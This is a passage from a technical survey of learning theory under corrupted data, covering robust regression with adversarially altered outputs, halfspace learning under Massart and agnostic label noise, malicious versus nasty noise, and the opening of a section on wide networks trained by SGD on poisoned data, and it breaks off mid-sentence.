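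It stops when the second step barely reduces the sum. In the first step, the learner may discard only slightly more than a share η of the examples. It must also satisfy a spectral constraint, so called because it limits the eigenvalues of a matrix. For every direction p, the discarded examples must satisfy

Σ (1 − a_t)(pᵀx_t)² ≤ η Σ (pᵀx_t)² + a small allowance.

The constraint prevents the learner from discarding every example of a rare kind of input. If one car in twenty is a sports car and the learner may discard a tenth of its examples, it could discard every sports car without the constraint, but only about a tenth of them with it. That is enough, because the attacker can corrupt only randomly chosen examples and so has corrupted only about a tenth of the sports cars. The constraint replaces the assumption, used by earlier methods for robust regression, that the inputs are well spread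 out.

Take x = ±1 and a true weight of 2 again, with exact honest outputs, and let the attacker subtract x from 30 per cent of the outputs (η = 0.3), so that the corrupted examples fit a weight of 1. At w = 0 the honest examples have the larger errors, so the learner first discards 30 per cent of the sample, all of it honest. The remaining examples are 40 per cent of the sample that is honest and 30 per cent that is corrupted, and least squares on them gives w ≈ 1.57. The corrupted examples now have the larger errors, so the learner discards all of them in the second round and finds w = 2.

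If η is 0.4, the learner first keeps all the corrupted examples, which make up 40 per cent of the sample, and enough honest examples to make up another 20 per cent. Fitting these gives w = 1.33. The honest examples still have the larger errors, so the learner discards the same ones again and w stays at 1.33. Ordinary least squares would have given 1.6.

### Why the alternation fails at one third

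When the honest outputs are exact and the sample is large, a short calculation gives the limit. Suppose the algorithm has stopped at w. Let r = w − w*, and let S be the sum of (rᵀx_t)² over all the examples.

The honest examples that the learner kept pull w towards w*. Because the attacker gets examples at random, the honest examples would contribute at least about (1 − η)S to this pull if the learner kept them all. The spectral constraint lets the learner discard at most about ηS of that contribution, so the remaining pull is at least about (1 − 2η)S.

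The corrupted examples can contribute at most about ηS in the opposite direction, which follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to two bounds. First, the learner chose the weights that minimize the squared error of w, so the squared errors of the corrupted examples it kept add up to no more than those of the uncorrupted examples it discarded, which total at most ηS. Second, the sum of (rᵀx_t)² over the corrupted examples is also at most about ηS.

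The algorithm can stop only where the push is at least as strong as the pull, so (1 − 2η)S ≤ ηS. If η < 1/3, this requires S = 0, so w predicts every clean output correctly.

When exactly one third of the examples are corrupted, the learner can keep all the corrupted examples and half of the honest ones, and settle halfway between the true rule and the attacker's rule. Chen and colleagues describe this selection of examples, but they say the algorithm gets stuck at the attacker's rule. Least squares on that selection would move the estimate away from that rule.

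For η between one third and one half, a sum-of-squares relaxation replaces the alternation. The relaxation is a larger convex problem that searches over w and the weights together. Its minimum is never higher than the smallest error that any permitted w and weights can achieve, so it cannot get stuck at a bad choice as a local search can. This raises the breakdown point, the corruption rate at which the guarantee fails, to one half, the highest possible against this attacker.

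### The error that remains

As the sample grows, the root-mean-square error on the clean outputs falls to at most order

ησ√log(1/η)

for any fixed η below one half. With σ = £500 and η = 0.05, this is about £43, ignoring the constant, however expensive the cars are.

No method can guarantee an error below order ησ, which is of order £25 for the car company. If every input equals 1, learning the weight means estimating the mean of a normal distribution from a sample in which the attacker has replaced a share η of the values, and it is known that no estimator can guarantee a smaller order of error for this problem. The median's error with noisy honest outputs, in the discussion of exact recovery for a ReLU unit, was therefore at least partly unavoidable.

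The method also works when the noise in the uncorrupted outputs has heavy tails, because it treats the most extreme of these outputs as if they were corrupted. This makes the estimate less accurate. If the noise has only a finite variance, the error limit rises to order σ√η, or about £112 in the example.

If honest outputs are exact, the bound goes to zero as the number of examples n grows, in proportion to

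R · (η log(min(n, d)) / n)^¼,

where d is again the number of entries in each input. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many examples. The slow rate comes from allowing arbitrary inputs. There could be as many weights as examples, with each example informative about only one weight, and then every corrupted output destroys the only information about some weight.

Like any guarantee under Huber contamination, the theorem also holds when the corruption probability β(x) varies with the input, as long as it never exceeds η. It bounds the parameter error too if λ, the smallest average of (pᵀx)² over unit vectors p, is positive. The distance from w to w* is then at most the root-mean-square error divided by √λ.

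Chen and colleagues extend the method to a learner who must predict each output before seeing it, while an opponent picks each input based on everything that has happened so far. Over T rounds, the total squared error is at most of order σ²η² log(1/η)·T, plus terms that grow more slowly than T. The opponent must pick each input before the coin toss decides whether he can corrupt the output, so this result is consistent with their proof that corrupted inputs make recovery impossible. The learner keeps using the same w while it collects a batch of examples, then fits the batch robustly. If the new fit's predictions differ too much from those of w, the learner cuts away part of the region that could contain w*, much as the ellipsoid search for a ReLU unit does.

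### Why convex losses do worse

The spectral constraint requires solving a semidefinite program in every round, which takes a lot of computation. Minimising a single robust loss, such as the absolute error, would take much less, and statisticians have used that method since the eighteenth century. But Chen and colleagues prove that no convex loss can match their guarantee. For any such loss, there is a regression problem where the minimiser's average squared error is at least of order η³Rσ, which grows with R.

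The example has one weight, whose true value is 0, and honest noise with σ = 1. Nearly all inputs equal 1, and a share η/(10R) equal −R. Inputs here can be as long as R, and the weight stays between −1 and 1, which only changes the units. Whenever the attacker gets an input of 1, he sets the response to a number slightly above R. He doesn't change the responses to the rare inputs.

With η = 0.1 and R = 1,000, one input in 100,000 equals −1,000. Least absolute deviations returns a weight of about 0.126. This barely affects predictions at the common inputs, but at −1,000 the model predicts −126 instead of 0. The average squared error is 0.17, and over 90% of it comes from the rare inputs. If R is 10,000, the weight is still 0.126, but the average squared error rises to 1.6. The unavoidable error, of order η²σ², is about 0.01 in both cases. Ordinary least squares, with no limit on the weight,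 returns a weight of about 9.1 when R is 1,000.

The argument for other convex losses is similar. The slope of a convex loss never falls as the error grows, so the loss is steepest at the corrupted outputs, which have the largest errors. The rare inputs are R times as long, but they are so infrequent that together they can offset at most a tenth of the corrupted outputs' push on the weight. The uncorrupted outputs at the common inputs must offset the rest, which they do only after the weight has moved by an amount of order η.

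SCRAM avoids this by discarding the attacker's answers in the first round and then using squared loss. When R is 1,000, the rare inputs count for ten times as much under squared loss as all the common ones together. Dividing each example by the length of its input, which protected least absolute deviations in the previous setting, would make matters slightly worse here, because it would remove what little influence the rare inputs have and raise the weight to 0.14.

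The lower bound is zero when σ is zero, so it doesn't contradict the exact recovery that least absolute deviations achieved on noiseless outputs. The bound also depends on rare, extreme inputs. Chen and colleagues note that if a condition on the inputs rules these out, an earlier result shows that the Huber loss, which is convex, reaches the optimal error.

### The Huber loss when the attacker cannot see the inputs

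The Huber loss treats small errors like squared loss and large errors like absolute loss. In the version that d'Orsi and his co-authors use, an error of t costs

- t²/2 if t is between −2 and 2,
- 2|t| − 2 otherwise.

The learner picks the weights that minimize the total Huber loss. Each example contributes its error times its input to the gradient, with the error capped at 2 in either direction.

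In their main theorem, the entries of the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the attacker fixes all the distortions before anyone draws the inputs. The clean fraction α is the share of distortions that are at most 1 in absolute value, so "clean" outputs may contain ordinary noise. If the number of examples n is at least a constant times d/α², the estimate w satisfies

‖w − w*‖² ≤ C · d/(α²n)

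for some constant C, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−d). The other distortions can be of any size, and the learner does not need to know α. For any fixed α above zero, the error tends to zero as the sample grows.

With 100 weights, d/α² is 400 if half of the outputs are clean, 10,000 if a tenth are, and one million if a hundredth are. Earlier results required either the number of examples to grow with d² or the clean fraction to be at least about 1/log n.

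The example with distortions of 100 shows where the factor α² comes from. With 1,000 examples, the attacker corrupts about 800. Each corrupted example pushes the weight up or down with a force of 2. Since the directions are random, all but about 28 of these pushes typically cancel, leaving a net push of about 57. The 200 uncorrupted examples together pull back with a force of 200 for each unit of error in the weight. The push and pull balance at an error of 57/200, or about 0.28, which is a tenth of the least-squares error. In general, the net push grows like √n and the pull like αn, so the error is proportional to 1/(α√n) and the squared error is proportional to 1/(α²n).

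d'Orsi and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Normal noise with standard deviation 1/α is at most 1 in size with a probability of order α, so it counts as oblivious corruption with that clean fraction. With such noise, even the best possible method has a squared error of order d/(α²n). Once α is below about √(d/n), the error does not shrink at all.

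They also give a faster algorithm for normally distributed inputs. To estimate the first weight, it divides every output by the first entry of the corresponding input and takes the median. It does the same for the other weights, subtracts the resulting predictions from the outputs, and repeats on fresh examples. The contributions of the other weights act as extra noise in each median, and this noise shrinks each round. The running time is proportional to the size of the data, but the learner must know an upper limit on the length of w*, and the squared error is larger by a factor of log d.

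If only k of the weights are nonzero, a version of this algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to k instead of d, up to logarithmic factors. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) develops further methods for this sparse case and for principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset.

### Why the limit of one half disappears

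An attacker who wants the data to look as if the true weights were w′ has to add (w′ − w*)ᵀx to the outputs. This distortion depends on x, so an attacker who can't see x can't produce it, no matter how many outputs he controls.

The learner can use the same fact to recognise the true weights. If it subtracts the correct predictions from the outputs, only the distortions and noise remain, and their distribution is the same at every input. If it subtracts the predictions of other weights w, the distribution shifts by (w* − w)ᵀx, which changes from input to input. In the example, subtracting 2x leaves 0 in 20 per cent of cases and 100 in the rest, at both inputs. Subtracting 102x leaves −100 and 0 at x = +1, but 100 and 200 at x = −1. The clean fraction affects how many examples the learner needs to notice such differences, but any positive fraction is sufficient with enough examples.

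This only works if the predictions of competing weights differ by an amount that varies with x. If every input equals 1, adding 100 to the responses has the same effect as adding 100x. The theorem for normal inputs avoids this problem because the inputs are equally likely to be positive or negative. d'Orsi and colleagues also prove a version for fixed inputs. It requires the distortions to be independent of each other and equally likely to be positive or negative, and each must be at most 1 in size with probability at least α.

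In this second version, the distribution of the distortion may differ from example to example, so the probability of corruption may depend on the input. For example, the dishonest worker could misprice 90 per cent of the vans and hardly any sports cars. The company can still learn the right weights from enough data as long as he tosses a fair coin to decide whether to raise or lower each price. The direction of his changes must not depend on the vehicle.

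The fixed inputs must also be well spread. For any change to the weights, no group of about d/α² examples may account for more than 81 per cent of the total squared change in the predictions. Some such condition is necessary. If only one output in a hundred is clean and ten descriptions in the sample mention a sunroof, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the attacker has corrupted the outputs for all ten. If the distortions are large enough, nobody can then work out what a sunroof is worth.

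For linear rules, the learner can remove the requirement that distortions be symmetric by pairing up the examples and subtracting one from the other in each pair. The difference between the two outputs equals w*ᵀ applied to the difference between the inputs, plus the difference between the two distortions, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Subtracting may reduce the clean fraction from α to about α², and it cancels any constant term in the prediction. This doesn't work for a ReLU unit, because the difference between two ReLU outputs is generally not the output of a ReLU unit.

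### Nonlinear models and lists of candidates

*Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions* extends recovery to generalized linear models, whose true output is g(w*ᵀx) for a known nondecreasing function g with slope at most 1, such as the ReLU. The inputs may follow any distribution on vectors of length at most 1, and the uncorrupted outputs may contain normal noise. The distortions need not be symmetric, but they must be independent of the inputs and equal to zero with probability at least α. The aim is to find a w that predicts accurately, as measured by the average of |g(wᵀx) − g(w*ᵀx)|.

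Under these conditions, the data may not determine the true model. Suppose the car company's model includes a base price that applies to every car, and a worker adds £300 to 70 per cent of the prices without reading the cars' descriptions. The company would receive the same data if every car were worth £300 more and the worker had instead subtracted £300 from the other 30 per cent. The company can learn how much more one car is worth than another, but not the base price.

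The paper states this as an exact condition. For any two weight vectors whose predictions differ by more than Δ on average, and for every constant A, the difference between their predictions must be more than τ away from A on more than a fraction τ of the inputs. If this holds for some positive τ, the algorithm returns a single answer with an error of order Δ. If two weight vectors violate the condition, telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/τ examples for a given noise level. If no positive τ works, no finite number of examples is enough.

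A ReLU unit often satisfies the condition when a linear rule with a base price would not. Where the unit is inactive, its true output is 0, so the learner observes only the distortions and noise. It can then compare these with what it observes where the unit is active.

The algorithm has three stages.

1. It guesses how much more often the distortion plus noise is positive than negative. It tries a fine grid of values c between −1 and 1, because it cannot observe this number directly.
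2. For each guess it runs a form of gradient descent. At each step it moves w along the average of (sign(y − g(wᵀx)) − c)·x and saves the result as a candidate.
3. It compares the candidates in pairs and rejects those that do not fit the data.

With the right c, the second stage moves towards w* as long as the predictions are poor. If the prediction at some input is too low, more outputs lie above it than expected from the guess, because all the exact outputs there are above the prediction. The exact outputs make up at least a share α of the outputs, which is enough to give the steps a consistent direction. Like GLM-Tron, the update also uses examples at which a ReLU unit with the current weights would be inactive. The gradient of the absolute error ignores these examples, and the paper shows that it can therefore fail to distinguish w = 0 from the true weights.

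In the third stage, the learner tests a candidate u against another candidate v by comparing two groups of inputs, those where u predicts clearly more than v plus some constant and those where it predicts clearly less. If u is correct, the gaps between the outputs and u's predictions have the same distribution in both groups. If v is correct instead, u's gaps are shifted in opposite directions in the two groups, and the learner rejects u because the share of gaps above a suitable level differs between them.

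This test does not eliminate candidates whose predictions differ from the true function by nearly the same constant at almost every input, so when the condition fails, the algorithm returns a list of candidates. One predicts the clean outputs to within the required accuracy, and the others are roughly shifted copies of the true function. The length of the list and the running time are polynomial in the number of examples. The number of examples needed again grows in proportion to 1/α², up to logarithmic factors, and also increases with the required accuracy.

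The paper shows that only one answer on the list remains possible if the learner knows how often the distortion plus noise falls below zero. For example, the company could determine the price level if it knew that the worker's lies were too high as often as too low, but not if it knew only that he never saw the cars.

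## Linear classifiers with randomly flipped labels

When each output is a label, either +1 or −1, the attacker can corrupt an example only by flipping its label. Every flip is a distortion of size 2, so a distortion bound no longer restrains him. His power depends on how often he can flip labels and at which inputs.

The standard linear classifier is a halfspace, f(x) = sign(wᵀx), which outputs +1 if wᵀx is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. The inputs with wᵀx = 0 form a flat boundary perpendicular to w. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change any label, so only the direction of w* matters, and researchers usually assume w* has length 1. The car company could use a halfspace to decide which cars to buy (+1) and which to turn down (−1).

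Under Massart noise, the attacker flips the label at x with probability β(x), which is at most η, a known limit below one half. Researchers usually measure a classifier h by its misclassification error, the share of observed labels that it gets wrong. Even the true halfspace gets some of them wrong. Its error, called OPT, is the average of β(x). Any other classifier has error

OPT + the average of (1 − 2β(x)) over the inputs where h and f disagree, counting all other inputs as zero.

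No classifier can therefore do better than OPT. OPT equals η if β(x) = η at every input, but it can be far smaller if the attacker flips labels at only a few inputs.

### Why fewer flips can do more harm

If the flip rate is η everywhere, the average label at an input x is (1 − 2η)f(x). The noise shrinks every such average by the same known factor, so a learner that uses averages can correct for it. Any class of functions that a statistical-query algorithm can learn from clean labels is therefore also learnable at a constant flip rate (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022, *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*). When the flip rate β(x) varies with x, the learner doesn't know the factor 1 − 2β(x) at each input. An attacker can then give some inputs more weight in the averages by flipping fewer of their labels.

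This matters because learners rarely minimise the misclassification error directly. It jumps whenever the boundary crosses an input, which makes it hard to minimise, so they use a convex surrogate loss instead. One example is the leaky-ReLU loss. A wrong answer costs (1 − λ)|wᵀx| and a right answer earns λ|wᵀx|, where λ is a number that the learner picks. If err(w, x) is the chance that the answer at x differs from the observed label, the average loss at x is

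(err(w, x) − λ) · |wᵀx|.

Suppose there are two equally common inputs, (0.8, 0.6) with true label +1 and (0.2, −0.1) with true label −1. The true weights are (0, 1), and η and λ are both 0.3. The learner chooses the weights of length 1 that minimise the average loss.

| Flips at (0.8, 0.6) | Flips at (0.2, −0.1) | Labels flipped overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | both inputs right |
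| 0% | 30% | 15% | (0.2, −0.1) wrong |

With constant flips, a right answer has an average loss of 0 and a wrong one has an average loss of 0.4|wᵀx|, so the learner classifies both inputs correctly. If the attacker stops flipping labels at the first input, a right answer there has an average loss of −0.3|wᵀx|, and turning w towards that input lowers the total loss. The learner ends up with weights of about (0.59, 0.81), which give wᵀx = 0.96 at the first input and 0.04 at the second. The second input now gets the wrong label, but this adds little to the loss because wᵀx is so close to 0 there. The learner therefore gets half of the true labels wrong, even though the attacker flips only half as many labels as before.

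*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) proves that no other convex loss avoids this problem, even when the data have a margin γ, meaning that every input x has length at most 1 and satisfies |w*ᵀx| ≥ γ. For any decreasing convex function of y·wᵀx, the paper constructs data where the minimiser gets a share η/(8γ) of the labels wrong, up to a maximum of one half. With η at 1 per cent and γ at 0.0025, the minimiser gets half the labels wrong, which is no better than random guessing.

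Their proof treats two kinds of loss separately. If a loss rises much more steeply for wrong answers than it falls for right ones, a few flips at an input far from the true boundary can move the learned boundary away from it. If the decrease for right answers is larger, the learner misclassifies inputs near the boundary to get a lower loss on distant ones, which can happen even with no flips. The leaky-ReLU loss with λ = η has this second weakness. It is tuned to a particular flip rate and can fail when the attacker flips labels less often.

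### Setting aside the region already classified well

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos nevertheless use the leaky-ReLU loss in the first efficient algorithm with a useful guarantee for arbitrary inputs. It returns a classifier with misclassification error at most η + ε, in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the number of bits in the inputs. The problem had been open since 1988. Until then, no known efficient algorithm could guarantee an error of 49 per cent with 1 per cent Massart noise, even for rules of the form "at least one of these features is present".

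Their algorithm doesn't trust the fitted weights everywhere. It sets λ = η + ε and repeats three steps.

1. It minimises the leaky-ReLU loss on the inputs that it has not yet dealt with, using stochastic gradient descent.
2. It looks for a threshold T such that the fitted weights make few errors on the inputs with |wᵀx| ≥ T. This region must contain at least a share γε of the remaining inputs.
3. It stores w and T, sets that region aside and returns to the first step with the rest.

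The algorithm stops when less than a fraction ε of the inputs remains. To classify a new input x, it goes through the stored pairs in order and uses the first w for which |wᵀx| reaches its threshold. The resulting classifier is therefore a list of halfspaces rather than a single halfspace.

A suitable threshold always exists. At the true weights, the average loss at each input is (β(x) − λ)|w*ᵀx|, which is at most −γε, so the fitted weights also have a negative average loss. Since |wᵀx| lies between 0 and 1, it equals the share of thresholds T in that range with T ≤ |wᵀx|. The average loss is therefore an average over all thresholds, where each T contributes the sum of err(w, x) − λ over the inputs with |wᵀx| ≥ T. Because this average is negative, at least one threshold contributes a negative amount, and the error on the inputs beyond that threshold is below λ.

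In the two-input example, any threshold between 0.04 and 0.96 sets aside the first input, which the fitted weights always label correctly. The next fit uses only the second input, so it labels that input correctly too.

The proof uses the Massart condition only to show that the true weights have a negative loss. Because β(x) is at most η at every input, their loss is negative on whatever region remains, so the algorithm can start again there.

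Without a margin, the algorithm first removes outliers and rescales the remaining inputs so that they vary enough in every direction, much as the exact-recovery method for a ReLU unit does. It then needs on the order of d³b³/ε⁵ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where b is the number of binary digits.

### Fewer examples and a single halfspace

Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Classification Under Misspecification*, gave the first algorithm that achieves error η + ε with a single halfspace. Two independent papers then cut the number of examples much further for data with a margin. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* introduces an algorithm called Perspectron, which updates its weights after each example by

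w ← w + s · (y − (1 − 2η)·sign(wᵀx)) · x / (|wᵀx| + γ),

where s is a step size. Without the division, this would be an ordinary gradient step on the leaky-ReLU loss with λ = η. The division largely cancels the factor |wᵀx|, which caused the trouble in the two-input example. At the misleading weights (0.59, 0.81), it makes the second input count about eight times as much relative to the first, and the average step then turns the boundary back towards the true one.

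In *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025) divide the loss by the larger of |vᵀx| and γ/2, where v is the weight vector from the previous step. Each loss in the sequence is convex because v stays fixed while the learner adjusts w.

The table shows the number of examples for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

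| Method | Growth of the sample | Examples | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 3.2 billion | η + ε |
| Chen, Koehler and colleagues | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 80 million | η + ε |
| Perspectron; Diakonikolas and Zarifis | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 | η + ε |
| Unlimited computing time | 1/(γ²ε) | 2,000 | OPT + ε |

The best known efficient algorithms for a constant flip rate also need about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, and there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ε². Reaching error η + ε is therefore no harder under Massart noise than at a constant flip rate. But under Massart noise the best possible error may be far below η + ε, which is the best possible at a constant rate.

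### The gap between η and the best achievable error

Suppose one car in twenty is a van, and the dishonest worker flips the labels of 30 per cent of the vans and no others. OPT is then 1.5 per cent, but the algorithms guarantee only that the error is at most 30 per cent plus ε. On the true labels, the error could be as high as 31.5 per cent plus ε. A program that always answers "buy" also meets this guarantee if the company should buy more than 70 per cent of the cars it sees.

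If OPT is below η by ξ, the algorithm of Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos reduces the error below η by an amount of order γ²ξ². For γ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.2, the improvement is 0.0004 times a small constant. They also prove that replacing the leaky-ReLU loss with another convex loss in the same procedure cannot bring the error below order η.

With unlimited computing time, a learner can do much better, reaching error OPT + ε from about d/((1 − 2η)²ε) examples, ignoring logarithms. But Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) showed in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee an error below order η, even when OPT tends to zero as d grows. Nasser and Tiegel removed the remaining constant factor by showing that, for every η up to one half, a statistical-query algorithm that guarantees an error below η needs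 either more than polynomially many queries or extremely precise answers. This is true even if the flip rate is 0 at almost every input and exactly η at the rest.

In the hard data sets, each input lists the powers and products of a smaller set of numbers, so a halfspace can represent a complicated rule about those numbers. A fraction η of the labels are −1 and the rest are +1. The underlying numbers follow a normal distribution in every direction except one secret direction, along which the two labels occupy alternating intervals that hardly overlap. The attacker flipped the few −1 labels in the overlap, and all other labels are correct. A learner who knew the secret direction could classify almost everything correctly. But along that direction, each label's distribution matches so many moments (averages of powers) of the normal distribution that approximate averages do not reveal it. Without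 knowing the direction, the learner can do no better than answer +1 every time, which is wrong for a fraction η of the labels.

The problem becomes easy again if flips are rare enough. When OPT is of order log(d)/d, the probability that a batch of d examples contains no flips shrinks only polynomially in d. A learner who tries polynomially many batches will therefore find a clean one, which ordinary linear programming can fit.

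A statistical-query bound does not rule out algorithms that examine individual examples. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an error below order η, assuming that the Learning with Errors problem takes nearly exponential time. This problem requires solving a system of linear equations in modular arithmetic after small random errors have been added, and much of modern cryptography relies on its difficulty.

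### When the learner can recover the direction

These lower bounds use specially constructed inputs. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) shows that a learner can recover the true halfspace to any accuracy if the inputs are well spread. Karmakar and Mukherjee call this result the classification counterpart of their own theorem for one ReLU unit.

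The inputs must have mean zero and equal variance in all directions, and very long inputs must be rare. When the inputs are projected onto any plane through the origin, their density must be at most U everywhere and at least 1/U within a distance R of the origin. Normal distributions, Laplace distributions and the uniform distribution over any convex body all qualify once they are centred and rescaled. All are log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of their density is concave.

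The learner runs stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed version of the misclassification error. It replaces the jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary with an S-shaped curve of width about σ. The resulting loss is not convex, so gradient descent might stop at a point that is not the minimum. But if σ is small enough, every point where the slope is close to zero lies near w* or −w*. More precisely, at any w that makes an angle of more than θ with both of them, the slope is at least

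R²(1 − 2η)/(32U), provided that σ ≤ (R/8U)·√(1 − 2η)·sin θ.

A check on fresh labels then distinguishes w* from −w*, because w* gets fewer than half of them wrong.

The proof considers the inputs that influence the slope, which lie in a thin band around the current boundary. On average, most of them turn the boundary towards the true one. The exceptions lie in a patch near the origin, between the two boundaries. Halving σ halves the area of the band but quarters that of the patch, so for a small enough σ the helpful inputs outweigh the others. The density condition ensures that areas translate into shares of the data. Flips multiply the average pull of each input by 1 − 2β(x), which is at least 1 − 2η, so they weaken it but cannot reverse it. The error therefore has no floor, unlike that of the thresholded algorithm for a ReLU unit.

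For log-concave inputs, the algorithm needs about d/ε⁴ examples to predict all but a fraction ε of the true labels correctly. The number also grows with 1/(1 − 2η)¹⁰, a factor of about 9,500 at η = 0.3 and ten billion at η = 0.45.

With inputs like these, a w with low error also points in nearly the right direction, because the share of true labels it gets wrong is at least R²/U times the angle between w and w*. For normal inputs the share is exactly the angle divided by π, so an error of 1 per cent means the direction is off by 1.8 degrees. The length of w* remains unknown because it doesn't affect the labels.

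A margin makes it impossible to recover the direction exactly, even from clean data. If no input lies within γ of the boundary, any weights within γ of w* give the same labels as w*. Exact recovery requires inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary, where small changes in w affect the labels.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions for normally distributed inputs. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) covers boundaries that do not pass through the origin and allows η = ½, so some labels may carry no information. Nasser and Tiegel report that the known algorithm for η = ½ takes quasi-polynomial time, meaning the exponent in the running time grows logarithmically.

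The attacker does not change the inputs, so a learner can test whether they are normally distributed. The algorithm in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) runs such tests before it returns a classifier. If the inputs are normal and the labels satisfy the Massart condition, the algorithm accepts the data with high probability. If the data pass the tests, the classifier's error is close to optimal with high probability. The algorithm needs many examples, because the number required is d raised to a power that grows with 1/(1 − 2η) and with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

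### Flips on a subset the attacker chooses

In the agnostic model, the attacker sees the data and chooses which share η of the labels to flip. Setting regions aside then no longer works, because it relies on the true halfspace being right most of the time in whatever region remains. An attacker who can flip 5 per cent of all labels could make all the flips within one tenth of the inputs, so that half of the labels there would be wrong.

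Researchers believe that, for arbitrary inputs, no efficient algorithm in this model can do even slightly better than guessing, even if OPT tends to zero as d grows. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, proves hardness results by assuming that problems such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) are difficult. Under the same assumption, he shows that reaching error OPT + ε takes time of at least about d raised to the power 1/ε², even when the inputs are normal. For ε = 0.1 the exponent is around 100, ignoring constants, whereas under Massart noise the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) bases a hardness result for boundaries that pass through the origin on the difficulty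 of Learning with Errors. Efficient algorithms for normal and log-concave inputs can still reach an error of a constant times OPT.

Corrupting examples at random positions may not help the learner if the attacker can also change the inputs. Blanc and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary input distributions, malicious noise, where the positions are random, is equivalent to nasty noise, where the attacker chooses them. A nasty attacker can do everything an agnostic one can, so if learning halfspaces is hard in the agnostic model, it is also hard under malicious noise. The guarantee of η + ε under Massart noise depends on clean inputs as well as random positions.

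The equivalence fails for a fixed input distribution. In Blanc and colleagues' counterexample, the labels of certain inputs encode a secret key, with each bit repeated many times. An attacker who controls a random share of the examples cannot remove the honest copies of a bit. He can add copies with the opposite label, but the learner can then detect the contradiction and treat the bit as unreliable. An attacker who chooses which examples to corrupt can replace the honest copies, so the learner receives a wrong bit with no contradiction. Because the encoded keys contain few 1s, he can change them all to 0s and erase the key without creating any contradictory labels.

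Choosing which examples to corrupt gives an attacker much less advantage against algorithms that ignore contradictions, meaning that their output stays the same when the same input is added to the sample twice, once with each label. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, Blanc and colleagues can convert it into one that tolerates nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c below one half. The factor of two arises because a malicious attacker, who controls a random share of the examples, needs one false example to cancel an honest one and another to take its place, while a nasty attacker can replace the honest example directly. They also show that this factor is unavoidable if one-way functions exist.

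Recent work on halfspaces studies when a learner can withstand these stronger attackers. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) lists earlier efficient algorithms whose tolerable noise rate shrinks with the target error ε. The rate is of order ε/d for arbitrary inputs in d dimensions and εγ for data with margin γ. For ε = 0.05, d = 100 and γ = 0.1, these are 0.05 and 0.5 per cent, ignoring constants. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) gives an algorithm whose tolerable noise rate does not shrink with ε, provided the data have a margin and come from a mixture of log-concave distributions. The algorithm also works when the attacker chooses which labels to flip. If only s of the weights are nonzero, the number of examples it needs is polynomial in s and log d.

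## Very wide networks trained by stochastic gradient descent

A linear classifier can learn a complicated rule if it is given suitable features of the inputs instead of the raw inputs. A very wide two-layer network behaves almost like such a classifier. Its random starting weights determine the features, which hardly change during training. Two early papers on corrupted training data, from 2019 and 2021, use this fact to prove that gradient descent can learn to predict well despite the corruption. More recent work studies networks whose features do change during training.

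### Why a wide network is almost linear

In their 2021 paper on data poisoning, Wang and colleagues study the network

f(x) = (1/√m) · [a₁σ(w₁ᵀx) + … + a_mσ(w_mᵀx)],

where σ is the ReLU and m, the number of units, is the width. Each a_s is +1 or −1 at random and never changes. The entries of each w_s start as standard normal numbers, and SGD trains them on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). Inputs have length 1, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label.

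Suppose training has to raise the output at one input by 1. About half of the units are active there, so each active w_s only has to move by 2/√m in the right direction. With 10,000 units, this move is 0.02, while w_sᵀx typically has a size of about 1, so only about 0.4 per cent of the units switch off, compared with about 4 per cent when there are 100 units.

While no unit switches on or off, the output is a linear function of the weights. Training the network is then the same as training a linear model on a very long list of features. The list contains one copy of the input for each unit, with zeros replacing the copy if the unit was inactive at the start. Researchers call this the kernel regime, because training depends on the features only through their inner products for pairs of inputs. As the width grows, these inner products approach a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel.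 *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* shows that many other networks also become nearly linear in their weights if every unit has enough inputs.

With fixed features, the logistic loss is convex in the weights, so SGD can't get stuck the way it can with a single ReLU unit. Corrupted examples are also easier to analyse, because each one just adds an error to one gradient. For any convex loss, Wang and colleagues prove that if SGD takes n steps and the errors in the gradients have total length Z, the average of its weights has a loss above the minimum by at most order

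1/√n + Z/n.

They also construct a problem where no algorithm can do better. If Z grows no faster than √n, the attack does little harm. If the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the examples, Z can grow like n, and the bound then has an error floor like Neuro-Tron's.

### The separability assumption

Wang and colleagues assume that a linear classifier in the infinite-width features labels all clean data correctly with a margin γ. More precisely, there must be a function v that assigns a vector of length at most 1 to every possible starting weight vector z, such that

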